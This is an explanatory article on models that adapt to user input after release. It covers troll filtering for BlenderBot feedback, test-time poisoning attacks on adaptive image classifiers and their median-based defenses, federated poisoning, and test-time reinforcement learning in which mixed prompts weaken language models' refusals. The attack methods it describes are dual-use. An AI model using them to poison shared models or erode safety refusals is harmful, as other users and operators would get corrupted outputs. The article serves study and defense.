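Trust in a label is the probability the checking model assigns to it. α sets how much the message counts relative to its author's record. With α = 0.5, a label with a trust of 0.6 scores 0.75 if the user's other labels have an average trust of 0.9, but only 0.4 if their average is 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the message only in the second case.

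The table shows the final classifier's error, averaged over safe and unsafe messages so that random guessing would score 50%. Even with the perfect filter, which removes exactly the examples with wrong labels, the error is above zero because the task is hard and fewer examples are left to learn from.

| Users who are not helpers | What they submit | No filter | Combined filter | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
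| None | – | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Ordinary trolls | Typical messages, 80% of labels reversed | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Master trolls | Messages that are hard to classify, 80% of labels reversed | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Safe trolls | Mixed messages, all labelled safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | Mixed messages, all labelled unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | Typical messages, 80% of labels random | 16% | 8% | 6% |
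| Gaslight trolls | Subtly unsafe messages, all labelled safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

For ordinary trolls, removing individual messages reduced the error only to 19%, and removing whole users only to 23%. Removing users worked less well because it also discarded good data, since these trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly. The softer version reduced the error to 15%.

The filter made things worse against gaslight trolls, who submit only unsafe messages with no obvious warning signs and label them all safe. Ju and colleagues consider this kind of troll realistic. Against these trolls, none of the methods improved on training without a filter. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the training set contains no correctly labelled messages of this kind, which leaves the checking model little basis for disagreeing with the trolls.

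The researchers also tried the method on 527 messages from 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Users had not labelled their own messages, so the researchers scored each one with an existing safety classifier. Bad messages were easier to identify when the score took the same user's other messages into account. The test was small and covered only detection, since the researchers did not train a chatbot on the filtered conversations.

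### What BlenderBot learned from its users

The next version, BlenderBot 3x, did learn from the public. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) based their experiments in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* on more than 227,000 conversations from August to November 2022. They counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which means only two messages in a conversation of average length. By this standard, which they acknowledge is rather arbitrary, about 30% of the people who talked to the chatbot were adversarial.

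Xu and colleagues infer that much of the feedback from people who were abusive to the chatbot may be genuine. Paid raters agreed with 81% of the thumbs up in adversarial conversations, compared with 92% in ordinary ones. A filter that discarded everything from abusive users would therefore throw away many useful ratings.

The researchers used the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts whether people would judge a reply good or bad. Trained on 94,428 reactions from the public, it was right 80.7% of the time. This rose to 82.0% after a filter removed users whose ratings disagreed too often with the model's predictions. A model trained on a quarter as many ratings, all from paid workers, was right 88.8% of the time, and adding the filtered public ratings raised this to 89.2%.

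In the popular account, Tay picked up bad habits by imitating its users. One experiment by Xu and colleagues bears directly on this account. They trained a smaller version of BlenderBot 3 to imitate every message that users had written, good or bad, and the share of its replies that the reward model scored as good fell from 82.9% to 79.0%. When they used the reward model to sort the chatbot's own past replies, and trained the chatbot to produce more of the good ones and fewer of the bad ones, the share rose to 90.4%. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without the reward model, raised it only to 85.1%.

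A chatbot whose replies score well overall can still give unsafe replies in hostile conversations. The version with a general score of 90.4% gave safe replies in only 59.8% of the most hostile test conversations, compared with 64.2% for the original. The researchers then added training examples in which the chatbot changes the subject after an unsafe exchange. When it always used the same sentence to change the subject, it gave safe replies 99.4% of the time, but its general score fell to 39.7%, probably because it also used the sentence in harmless conversations. When the researchers varied the sentence and trained the chatbot not to use it when nothing was wrong, it gave safe replies 99.6% of the time and its general score stayed at 90.4%.

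In the final comparison, 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies were good, compared with 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's. This shows that a chatbot can improve by learning from a public that includes many hostile users. The result is weaker evidence that the troll filter helped, because the improvement also depended on paid ratings, existing safety data and a training method that learns from bad replies as well as good ones.

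The simulated trolls in the earlier experiments also did not try to evade the filter. A user could avoid having a record by opening a new account every few messages, or build a good one by labelling honestly most of the time. Ju and colleagues studied only one round of learning, leaving open whether errors would accumulate or correct themselves over repeated rounds of release and learning from users.

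## Poisoning image classifiers that adapt to their test data

Meta's researchers could look for trolls by comparing users' labels with a model's predictions. An image classifier that uses test-time adaptation (TTA) receives only pictures, so its operator has no labels to compare. A malicious picture can change the classifier's answers to other people's pictures in the same batch, and with some methods it can also worsen the answers later users get.

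### How a batch of images changes the classifier

Each layer of an image classifier turns a picture into numbers called activations, which measure how strongly certain features are present, such as an edge or a patch of fur. Each feature has its own channel. Many classifiers rescale every channel before passing it on, a step called batch normalization:

normalized activation = γ × (activation − mean) / standard deviation + β

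The standard deviation measures how widely the activations spread around their mean. The network learned the scale γ and the offset β during training.

A frozen classifier uses the mean and standard deviation of its training images, which can be badly wrong after release. Fog, for example, lowers contrast, so many activations may vary less than they did in training, and the old values no longer bring them into the range that later layers were trained on. The simplest form of TTA recomputes the mean and standard deviation from the batch of images the system is about to classify.

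This makes every answer depend on the whole batch. Suppose a batch holds 20 images, and one channel produces a single activation for each. (In a real network, each image contributes an activation for every position in the picture.) Nineteen honest images give activations with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. The twentieth image comes from an attacker and gives an activation of 20. Then

mean = 20 / 20 = 1

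variance = (19 × 1 + 20²) / 20 − 1² = 19.95

standard deviation = √19.95 ≈ 4.47

With γ = 1 and β = 0, an honest activation of 2 would have stayed at 2 without the attacker's image, but with it becomes (2 − 1)/4.47, or about 0.22. An honest activation of 0.5 becomes −0.11, and since many networks set negative values to zero in the next step, that feature disappears. If the attacker could produce an activation of 200, honest activations of 0 and 2 would become −0.23 and −0.18, so later layers would receive nearly the same value for both. The attack has these effects without changing the honest images or the network's trained parameters.

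Real attackers can't choose activations freely, because they control only pixels, which have a limited range. But a network may contain dozens of these steps, and a distortion in one carries over into the next.

Many TTA methods also take a gradient step. TENT, for example, adjusts γ and β to make the classifier's predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p

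where p is the probability that the classifier gives to each class. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, while 90% cat and 10% dog has an entropy of 0.33. TENT moves γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the average entropy of the batch.

Other methods train the model on its own guesses, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. The hard version uses the most probable class as the label, and the soft version uses the probabilities of all the classes. Robust pseudo-labelling (RPL) uses a training objective that is less sensitive to wrong guesses.

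Adaptation can improve accuracy greatly. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) tested a classifier on small pictures with severely altered contrast. It got 19% of them right when frozen and 84% right after TENT had adapted it to 40 batches of such pictures. An operator who switched adaptation off for safety would sometimes lose a lot of accuracy.

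### Changing other people's answers within one batch

To exploit batch normalization, an attacker has to find pixels that push the activations of many layers in a useful direction at once. Wu and colleagues call their method for doing this the Distribution Invading Attack. If H stands for the honest images in a batch and M for the malicious ones, the attacker chooses M to minimise

loss(the adapted classifier's prediction for the target image, the label that the attacker wants)

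where the adapted classifier is the one that results from adaptation to H and M together. The problem is bilevel, meaning that one optimisation sits inside another. To judge any candidate M, the attacker first has to work out how the system would adapt to it.

Solving both levels exactly takes a lot of computation. Most TTA methods take only one small gradient step per batch, so Wu and colleagues ignore that step and model only the recomputed means and standard deviations, which follow directly from the images. The attacker can then calculate how a slight change to each pixel in the malicious images would affect the loss, adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeat. This simplification also means the attacker doesn't need to know which TTA method the system uses, as long as the method recomputes these statistics.

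By changing the loss, the attacker can pursue three goals:

- In a targeted attack, the classifier gives one particular honest image a label of the attacker's choice.
- In an indiscriminate attack, the classifier makes as many mistakes as possible on all the honest images in the batch.
- In a stealthy targeted attack, the classifier mislabels the target but stays accurate on the other honest images.

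Wu and colleagues tested the attack on standard image sets with added noise, blur, fog and similar defects. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, while ImageNet-C contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Each batch held 200 images. The table gives the share of trials in which a targeted attack caused the model to give a randomly chosen wrong label to a randomly chosen image that the attacker had not altered. The ranges cover six TTA methods.

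| Images | 5% malicious | 10% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23–26% | 46–55% | 83–93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 26–47% | 72–94% | 99.9–100% |
| ImageNet-C | 93–99% | 100% | – |

Ten malicious images in a batch of 200 were almost always enough for the attack to succeed on ImageNet-C, but they failed about three times out of four on CIFAR-10-C. The network's design also matters. When the model adapted only by recomputing its batch normalization statistics, 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C succeeded in 93% of trials against a network with 28 batch normalization layers and in 79% against one with 16. Wu and colleagues suggest that each extra layer gives the attacker another way to influence the predictions.

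The attack ignores the gradient step that some methods take, but that step gave little protection. With ten malicious images on ImageNet-C, the methods that take it were at most 6.7 percentage points less vulnerable than the method that only recomputes the statistics.

In an indiscriminate attack on ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on benign images from 43–48% to 70–79%, depending on the TTA method. A stealthy attack on CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images still hit its target in more than 75% of trials, while accuracy on the other benign images fell by only about two points. A loss that small would be hard to notice even if the operator could measure accuracy, which usually requires labels.

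The malicious images can look ordinary. When Wu and colleagues limited each pixel change to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is almost invisible, the attack still succeeded nearly 100% of the time on ImageNet-C with 32 malicious images. They also added artificial snow to clean photographs, in patterns designed to serve the attack. With 20 of these images placed among other snowy pictures, the attack succeeded in 64–68% of trials.

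These figures depend on the white-box access described earlier, to the classifier's parameters and the honest images, and on the attacker's images landing in the same batch as the target. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such access may be hard to get in practice. They suggest that an attacker might use pictures from the internet in place of the honest images, but they did not test how well that would work.

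### Damage that outlasts the batch

If a system only recomputes its statistics for each batch, the effect of a malicious image ends with that batch, but TENT's changes to γ and β carry over to later ones. According to Cong and colleagues, TENT classifies each batch using fresh statistics and the existing γ and β, then takes a gradient step that changes how it classifies the next batch. An attacker can therefore harm people who submit pictures later, and can add to the damage with every batch.

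Cong and colleagues assume a weaker attacker than Wu's, who sees neither the parameters nor the classifier's answers. The attacker does know which TTA method the system uses, and can collect pictures that resemble its training data. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate model, a stand-in for the classifier that the attacker cannot inspect.
2. The attacker alters ordinary pictures so that adapting to them would harm the surrogate. Against TENT and RPL, the altered pictures make the surrogate as uncertain as possible, which leads to large and misleading updates. Each pixel changes by at most 32 steps out of 255.
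3. The attacker submits the pictures to the real system, relying on the fact that pictures which confuse one network often confuse another.

The surrogate can be quite different from its target. To attack TENT and RPL, Cong and colleagues used an older type of network as the surrogate and trained it on pictures from another source. The pictures they poisoned with it still reduced the accuracy of every classifier they tried.

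Their most striking result did not need a surrogate at all. DUA, short for dynamic unsupervised adaptation, processes one picture at a time and keeps a running average of the batch normalization statistics:

new average = (1 − w) × old average + w × value from the current picture

This is the same rule as for the drifting detector's centre, with w in place of η. In these experiments, w starts at about 0.1 and shrinks gradually to 0.005. The attacker only has to add random noise to ordinary pictures. After ten of these noisy pictures, one classifier's accuracy on undistorted pictures fell from 76.20% to 41.83%. So few were enough partly because, with weights this large at the start, the first ten pictures make up more than half of the running average.

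Cong and colleagues also attacked test-time training (TTT) in its original form, where the model trains by predicting which way up a picture is. They altered pictures so that the surrogate would misjudge all four orientations. A frozen classifier identified 62% of strongly blurred pictures correctly, while the adapting version got only 31% right after 50 poisoned pictures and 27% after 100. These networks used group normalization, which computes its statistics within each picture, so avoiding batch normalization does not prevent lasting damage. TTT was easier to damage than the other methods, probably because it retrains the network's entire feature extractor, while the others change only the batch normalization layers.

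Damaging TENT took far more poisoned pictures. One classifier using it lost about 20 points of accuracy after 40 poisoned batches of 200 pictures, or 8,000 in all. RPL was somewhat more resistant than TENT, but it also gained less from unpoisoned pictures.

### Where the poisoned images fall in the stream

An attacker on a shared service cannot choose which unpoisoned pictures arrive before and after the poisoned ones. Cong and colleagues therefore tried several arrangements and found that the order mattered a great deal.

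Mixing poisoned and unpoisoned pictures at random did much less damage than an unbroken attack. With half of a stream of 100 pictures poisoned, the TTT classifier got 88.5% of undistorted pictures right, compared with 93.4% without poison. With a fifth of the stream poisoned, TENT's accuracy fell by 2.9 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the kind of picture.

Adapting to unpoisoned pictures before the attack protected classifiers only slightly. Adapting to 5,000 of them raised the TTT classifier's accuracy on blurred pictures by 8.5 percentage points, but 100 poisoned pictures then lowered it by 22.6 points.

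Unpoisoned pictures that arrived after the poisoned ones repaired most of the damage. In one test, DUA received 500 of each, and its accuracy on blurred pictures was 66.2% when the poisoned pictures came first but 44.4% when they came last. Once w has fallen to 0.005, the latest 500 pictures supply about 92% of the running average, so the classifier largely reflects whichever kind it received most recently.

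Recovery was less complete with fewer honest pictures. After 20 poisoned pictures followed by 100 honest ones, DUA's accuracy reached 64.5%, about two points lower than after 500 honest ones. According to the update formula, the poisoned pictures still made up roughly a quarter of the running average at that point. Cong and colleagues conclude that a classifier will inevitably recover from their attacks if honest pictures keep coming, but that even a temporary loss of accuracy could cause an accident. This is a more serious concern for a car reading road signs than for an app that sorts photographs.

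### Taking away the attacker's advantages

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that both earlier studies may have exaggerated the danger. An attacker rarely has access to the changing parameters of a model on someone else's server, or to the pictures that other customers submit. An attacker also usually can't monopolise the service, or submit all the poisoned pictures before other customers submit theirs. This last criticism applies to only some of Cong's experiments, since others mixed poisoned pictures with honest ones or put the honest ones first.

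The attacker in the new study knows the classifier's architecture and its parameters at release, which is realistic when an operator builds on a public model. The attacker also sees the probability the system assigns to each class for the pictures they submit. After every poisoned batch, they train a copy of the released model to match the latest probabilities, so that the copy tracks changes to the model on the server.

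This copy worked almost as well as direct access to the current parameters. In one attack on TENT, the error rate on benign CIFAR-10-C pictures reached 73.9% with the copy and 73.6% with the real parameters. In another, it reached 54.1% with the copy and 56.8% with the real parameters, but only 38.1% when the attacker used the released model without updating it. Keeping the current parameters secret therefore offers little protection if the original parameters are public and the system returns detailed probabilities.

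The attacker still has to cause errors on pictures they cannot see. Su and colleagues found that ordinary poisoned pictures produced activations very different from those of honest pictures, so what the classifier learned from the poisoned pictures had little effect on how it classified the honest ones. They then required the poisoned pictures' activations in the network's intermediate layers to stay close to those of the unaltered pictures. In one of their attacks on TENT, this raised the error rate to 54.1%. Without the requirement, the error rate was 20.2%, hardly worse than with no attack.

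They combined this requirement with two goals. The high-entropy attack makes the classifier spread its probability evenly over all the wrong classes. The low-entropy attack makes the classifier confident in a wrong class, so the picture passes any filter that rejects pictures the classifier is unsure about. The low-entropy attack also spreads the wrong answers across classes, because some TTA methods give less weight to a stream dominated by one class.

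The table shows error rates on unpoisoned CIFAR-10-C pictures. Su and colleagues modified the earlier attacks in the table to fit the new restrictions. A frozen classifier had an error rate of 43.8%.

| TTA method | What it adds to simple self-training | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack | Cong and colleagues' attack | Stronger of the two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | Nothing | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
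| RPL | An objective less sensitive to wrong guesses | 21.0% | 21.9% | 22.4% | 72.4% |
| EATA | A filter for uncertain pictures and a penalty for forgetting | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| SAR | A filter and a more cautious gradient step | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | A slowly changing copy of the model, altered versions of each picture, and random resets | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
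| ROID | Regular mixing with the original parameters | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% |

Su and colleagues conclude that TTA methods are more robust than earlier work suggested. Their results support this for CoTTA and ROID, which lost less than three points here and remained far more accurate than a classifier that never adapted, but not for TENT and RPL, which became much less accurate than that classifier.

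On ImageNet-C, the frozen classifier's error rate was so high, at 82.1%, that adaptation helped even under attack. The strongest attack raised TENT's error rate from 63.5% to 78.0%, and ROID's rose from 53.4% to 59.9%. On CIFAR-100-C, TENT was worse than the frozen classifier even without an attack, at 60.3% against 46.2%, because it adapted badly to a long stream in which the type of defect kept changing. The strongest attack raised its error rate to 92.1%.

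The study is more realistic about what the attacker knows than about how much the attacker can send. The attacker poisoned half the pictures in the stream and could change each pixel by up to 30% of the full brightness range. A single customer of a busy service would rarely send half of its traffic.

The test may also understate one danger. According to the study's appendix, the poisoned pictures arrived in separate batches between batches of honest ones. This setup tests for lasting damage to the parameters, but poisoned pictures can distort the statistics of honest ones only when they share a batch. The weak results for Wu and colleagues' attack in the table therefore don't show that it would fail in mixed batches where the attacker cannot see the honest pictures.

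Su and colleagues also examined which precautions helped. They started from simple entropy minimisation and added one precaution at a time:

| Precautions | Error under the low-entropy attack | Error under the high-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Learn only from pictures the classifier is almost certain about | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Also require the same answer for altered copies of a picture | 24.0% | 20.1% |
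| Also let a slowly changing average of past models guide the updates | 20.2% | 19.8% |

The certainty filter halved the error under the high-entropy attack but did much less against the low-entropy one, which was designed with the filter in mind. With all three precautions, the error rate was close to the 19.7% that TENT had without an attack. Su and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to the full combination, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

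### Replacing the mean with the median

Slow updates and filters limit what a classifier learns from a batch, but they don't necessarily stop one picture from distorting the statistics for the others. Wu and colleagues proposed mixing the batch's statistics with the training statistics, which later pictures can't change. Suppose the training mean is 0 and the training standard deviation is 1. With weights of 60% for training and 40% for the batch, the mean in the earlier example would be 0.4 and the standard deviation 2.93. An activation of 2 from an unpoisoned picture would then become 0.55 instead of 0.22.

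Wu and colleagues combined this mixture with the use of only training-time statistics in the last few layers, where their attack caused the largest shifts. When a tenth of the batch was malicious, this cut the success rate of targeted attacks on ImageNet-C by about 50%, with almost no loss of accuracy. A larger number of malicious pictures could still overcome the defence. Relying too heavily on training-time statistics in the mixture also loses part of the benefit of adaptation.

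*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) instead changes how the classifier calculates the statistics, replacing the mean with the median, the middle value when the activations are sorted. An attacker can move a mean any distance with one sufficiently extreme value, but can't move the median outside the range of the unpoisoned values without controlling at least half of the batch. In the example, changing the attacker's activation from 20 to 20,000 would not move the median.

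The measure of spread gets less protection. MedBN still takes a mean there, averaging the squared distances from the median:

spread² = mean of (activation − median)²

If the median in the example stays at about 0, the spread is √20.95, or 4.58, slightly larger than before. An activation of 2 from an unpoisoned image becomes 0.44, which is better than 0.22 but still far from 2. Activations between 0 and 1 now stay positive, so the next step no longer erases them. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which gave a strong defence but made the classifier substantially less accurate.

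MedBN was a much stronger defence than Wu's mixture in the experiments, although this example suggests it should be weaker. In the table, success again means the target picture received the attacker's chosen label. The attacker knew the parameters, the whole batch and the defence, and the system recomputed its statistics without taking a gradient step.

| Images | Malicious images per 200 | Success with means | Success with medians | Error without attack, means | Error without attack, medians |
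|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

On ImageNet-C, Wu and colleagues' defence still allowed the attack to succeed in 32.2% of trials.

The results probably differ because the example starts with an extreme activation, whereas in a real network the attacker has to build up such values over many layers. Park and colleagues found that malicious and honest pictures produced similar activations in the early layers and diverged only in the deeper ones. With medians, the two groups stayed much closer throughout, so the extreme values that would inflate the spread mostly did not appear.

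MedBN reduces the threat but does not remove it. On CIFAR-10-C, when 80 of the 200 pictures were malicious, targeted attacks succeeded in 38.3% of trials, compared with 99.5% with ordinary means. Indiscriminate attacks also kept some of their effect. When the attacker poisoned every batch of a CIFAR-10-C stream, TENT's error rate on honest pictures was 35.7% with means and 25.8% with medians. Robust statistics can reduce the distortion within each batch, but TENT still takes a gradient step on pictures that an attacker has chosen, and the effects of those steps accumulate.

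Park and colleagues also tested filters on their malicious pictures, which the classifier tended to label confidently. These pictures made up 20% of each batch, and they still made up at least 15% of what remained after two existing filters removed pictures with uncertain predictions. This agrees with Su and colleagues' finding that a certainty filter does little against an attack that produces confident predictions.

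Using the median lowers accuracy by about three points on ImageNet-C when there is no attack, but by less than one point on the smaller images. Whether the protection justifies that loss depends on who else can add images to the batch. A factory that classifies only images from its own cameras is at less risk than a public service that combines uploads from strangers.

### When devices share their adaptations

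An operator can keep strangers' inputs out of a batch by letting each phone or camera adapt its own copy of the classifier. This protection weakens if the devices combine what they have learned. In federated learning, each device trains on its own data and sends only its parameter changes to a server, which averages them and sends a new shared model to the devices. This keeps the data private, but a harmful update from one device can spread to the others through the shared model.

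In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) study this risk for devices that adapt to unlabelled data while in use. Their attacker controls one device, cannot see any other device's data or updates, and takes part only in rounds for which the server selects that device. If 20 devices with equal amounts of data take part in a round, the attacker's update has a weight of one twentieth in the average.

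The attacker first uses recent changes in the shared model to estimate what the other devices will contribute. The attacker then creates poisoned pictures whose activations are close to those of ordinary pictures, much as in Su and colleagues' method, and lets the device adapt to them. The resulting update must stay within a size limit, because a server may reject or shrink unusually large ones. The damage spreads to devices that never received a malicious picture, and Iftee and colleagues report that such attacks substantially reduced accuracy across the shared system on standard sets of distorted pictures.

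## Language models that train on the questions they receive

A language model can also adapt to unlabelled inputs, namely the prompts people type. Prompts rarely come with a correct answer, so the update rule needs another learning signal. The model can predict each next word of the prompt, and training then adjusts its parameters to make the word that follows more likely. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) uses this signal to store information from a long text in a model's parameters as the model reads it. The model can also answer the same prompt many times and train on its most frequent answer.

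### How long the new weights last

In standard test-time training (TTT), the operator discards the new weights after each answer, so one customer's prompt should not affect the next customer's result as long as the server keeps their requests apart. But language model services normally answer many people at once with one shared set of weights. Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026) warn in *RW-TTT* that simply batching requests that each modify weights can corrupt one request's changes. Their system labels every step with the request it belongs to and applies each update only to that request's weights. With eight requests on one graphics processor, it ran about nine times as fast as handling them one after another, which also keeps them separate.

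Training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so the operator may care about customers' results even when customers can affect only their own. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that adapting to unaltered prompts alone weakened refusals on average, but had little effect on the larger models.

Some systems keep the weights longer but still don't share them. *WASP* (2026) gives each user a small set of additional weights and updates it after every few items in that user's history. Other systems can keep the weights for a single chat session. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026), Feng, Qu and colleagues found that hostile users got harmful answers from such a system more often than from a frozen model given the same messages, though a screening model flagged every attack before its final request.

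One person's prompts affect other people's answers when the operator keeps training a single set of weights on everyone's prompts. Test-time reinforcement learning can work this way.

### Training on a majority vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for problems with short, checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. The model writes 64 solutions to each problem, and a program extracts their final answers. Each solution receives a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The training step then uses 32 of the solutions, making those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

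If 24 of the 32 solutions give the answer 12 and eight give 15, then 12 wins the vote and the average reward is 0.75. The solutions that give 12 receive more than the average, so the update favours that answer, whether or not it is correct. Once all the solutions agree, every reward equals the average and the model stops learning from that problem.

The method can raise a model's scores substantially. One model with 7 billion parameters improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on a difficult American school competition without seeing any correct answers. In another test, a smaller model's average score ended more than 20 points above the original model's majority-vote score. A model can surpass its original majority vote because its votes improve as it trains. But the gains depended on what the model could already do. The smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest level of one problem set and 17 points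 on the hardest.

The most common answer to a hard problem is often wrong, but many of the rewards based on it can still be right. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and ten of 64 solutions say 7, five say 12 and the other 49 give scattered wrong answers. The method treats 7 as correct, so it wrongly rewards ten solutions and withholds a reward from the five correct ones. But it correctly gives nothing to the other 49, so 77% of the rewards are right. Zuo and colleagues found that the most common answer was initially correct for only 37% of problems in the difficult competition, while 92% of the rewards were correct. However, a high figure like 92% doesn't show that the rewarded solutions are correct, since all ten are wrong in the example above.

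Training on one set of problems also improved accuracy on others. On a shared service, that would let one customer's problems improve the answers other customers get, but harmful changes could spread the same way.

### How a vote amplifies a tendency

Suppose a model can respond to a certain prompt in only two ways, by refusing or by complying, and it refuses 60% of the time. If it responds 64 times, the chance that refusals win a majority is

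P(at least 33 refusals) = Σ C(64, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(64 − k), summed from k = 33 to 64

which is about 93%. Here C(64, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of 64. Compliance wins about 4% of the time, and the rest are ties. A model that refuses 55% of the time would reward refusal in about 75% of votes, and one that refuses 70% of the time would do so in more than 99.9%.

Each update tends to strengthen the model's existing preference, which makes the next vote more one-sided. For example, a model that complies 60% of the time will tend to comply more often after each update. Classifiers that adapt by becoming more confident have a similar weakness.

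More votes would not solve this problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by the model's own bias from errors caused by limited sampling. More votes reduce only the sampling errors. If the model usually gives the wrong answer, more votes make that answer more certain to win, and the operator generally can't detect this bias without outside information.

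Another approach, in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives more weight to solutions whose individual steps the model is confident about. This improved results on mathematics problems, but the signal still comes from the model itself.

When there are more than two possible responses, the most common one can win with far fewer than half the votes. If 30% of responses end with the same refusal and the other 70% comply in dozens of different ways, refusal will almost always win.

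### Harmful prompts among mathematics problems

Khattar and colleagues trained each of five small models on a mixture of competition mathematics problems and harmful prompts, with six harmful prompts for every ten mathematics problems. The harmful prompts came from three public collections, which the researchers tested separately. The models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and came from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. A standard run lasted 250 training steps.

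The researchers then measured how often each model responded harmfully to prompts it had not trained on from the same collection. This rate fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, stayed the same in one, and rose from 82% to 94% in the other.

Khattar and colleagues conclude that the training reinforces whichever behaviour already dominates. If "dominates" means the response the model gives most often, their results only partly fit. In three of the 15 combinations, the model complied more than half the time before training. Compliance rose to 94% in one of these, but it fell slightly in another, from 90% to 88%, and from 74% to zero in the third.

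The way the program counts votes may explain the difference. It takes the last word or word fragment of a response as the answer, even when the prompt is not a mathematics problem. Khattar and colleagues point out that refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while harmful responses end in many different ways. A refusal can therefore get the most votes even when most responses comply. A different rule for extracting answers might produce different results, so the method cannot be relied on to strengthen refusals.

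The added prompts may also not fully explain the stronger refusals. For one model with 3 billion parameters, training on mathematics alone reduced harmful compliance on one collection of prompts from 35% to 5%. When the training mixture also included harmful prompts from that collection, the rate fell only to 16%.

The harmful prompts also made the models worse at mathematics. The researchers extended the mixed runs to 350 steps to compensate for the smaller share of mathematics problems. In all 15 combinations, accuracy was still 1.5 to 14 percentage points lower than after training on mathematics alone. In eight, it was lower than before any training. The largest model's accuracy rose from 6.5% to 14% after training on mathematics alone, but fell to zero when the training also included one of the harmful collections.

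Even after the extension, the mixed runs still contained fewer mathematics prompts than the mathematics-only runs, about 1,750 compared with 2,000 at eight prompts per step. This shortfall might account for some of the smaller declines, but it could hardly explain a fall to zero.

Based on the training logs, a more direct cause seems to be that models had started to reuse stock phrases regardless of the question. One often wrote "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0", even when the answer was not 0. Someone who sent harmful prompts to a shared service could therefore make the model worse at mathematics for other customers, even if it refused all of those prompts.

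### Ordinary instructions and a simple filter

Khattar and colleagues also replaced the harmful prompts with 50 ordinary requests from a public collection of instructions. The table compares the effects on harmful compliance, always measured on the same harmful prompts.

| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | Mathematics and harmful prompts | Mathematics and ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
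| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 27% | 24% | 5% | 38% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 22% | 21% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 9% | 7% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 4–5% | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Ordinary instructions raised harmful compliance in all five models, by 11 to 16 points in three of them and by a small amount in the other two. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's rise from 22% to 25% may be due to chance, because its rate had already varied between 21% and 25% during training on mathematics alone.

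Khattar and colleagues suggest that the training rewards the models for following instructions, and that this makes them more willing to follow harmful ones too. Earlier research supports this explanation by showing that training a model on harmless instructions can weaken its refusals. However, the new experiments don't test the explanation separately, and it is not obvious that a vote on the last word of an open-ended response would reward following the instruction well.

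Whatever the cause, a model that trains on its users' prompts could become less safe without anyone attacking it. Screening out harmful prompts would not prevent this, because the prompts responsible contain nothing harmful.

The researchers also tried a simple filter that gives no reward unless the majority answer is a number. When harmful prompts were merely mixed in with the problems, the filter prevented both the stronger refusals and the loss of mathematical accuracy in the smallest model. It failed against prompts the researchers designed to exploit the training method, because it checks only the form of the final answer and not whether the response is harmful. The filter would also stop a general assistant from learning from most requests, since few have a numerical answer.

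### From small models to commercial services

Small open models are useful for studying how this kind of training goes wrong, because researchers can control every prompt, inspect the weights and repeat the training. Votes are counted the same way for a model of any size. But the model's starting tendencies determine what the vote amplifies, and large commercial models may refuse harmful requests much more consistently than these models did.

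The experiments differ from a commercial service in other ways. Harmful prompts would rarely make up three eighths of a service's traffic. Customers' questions would also be far more varied. The 50 ordinary instructions amounted to 60% of the mathematics set, which implies about 83 problems, so a model saw each one roughly 24 times in a standard run. Khattar and colleagues also left out a common precaution, a penalty that discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. Their figures therefore show that damage is possible but don't estimate how much a commercial provider should expect. Zuo and colleagues likewise trained on fixed sets of problems and left live streams to future work.

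Public accounts of commercial language models mostly describe methods other than test-time training. In January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that developers adjust a model's weights in large steps before deployment, and that praising a model during a chat does not change them. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* says that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data. Cursor's frequent updates use feedback training rather than test-time training.

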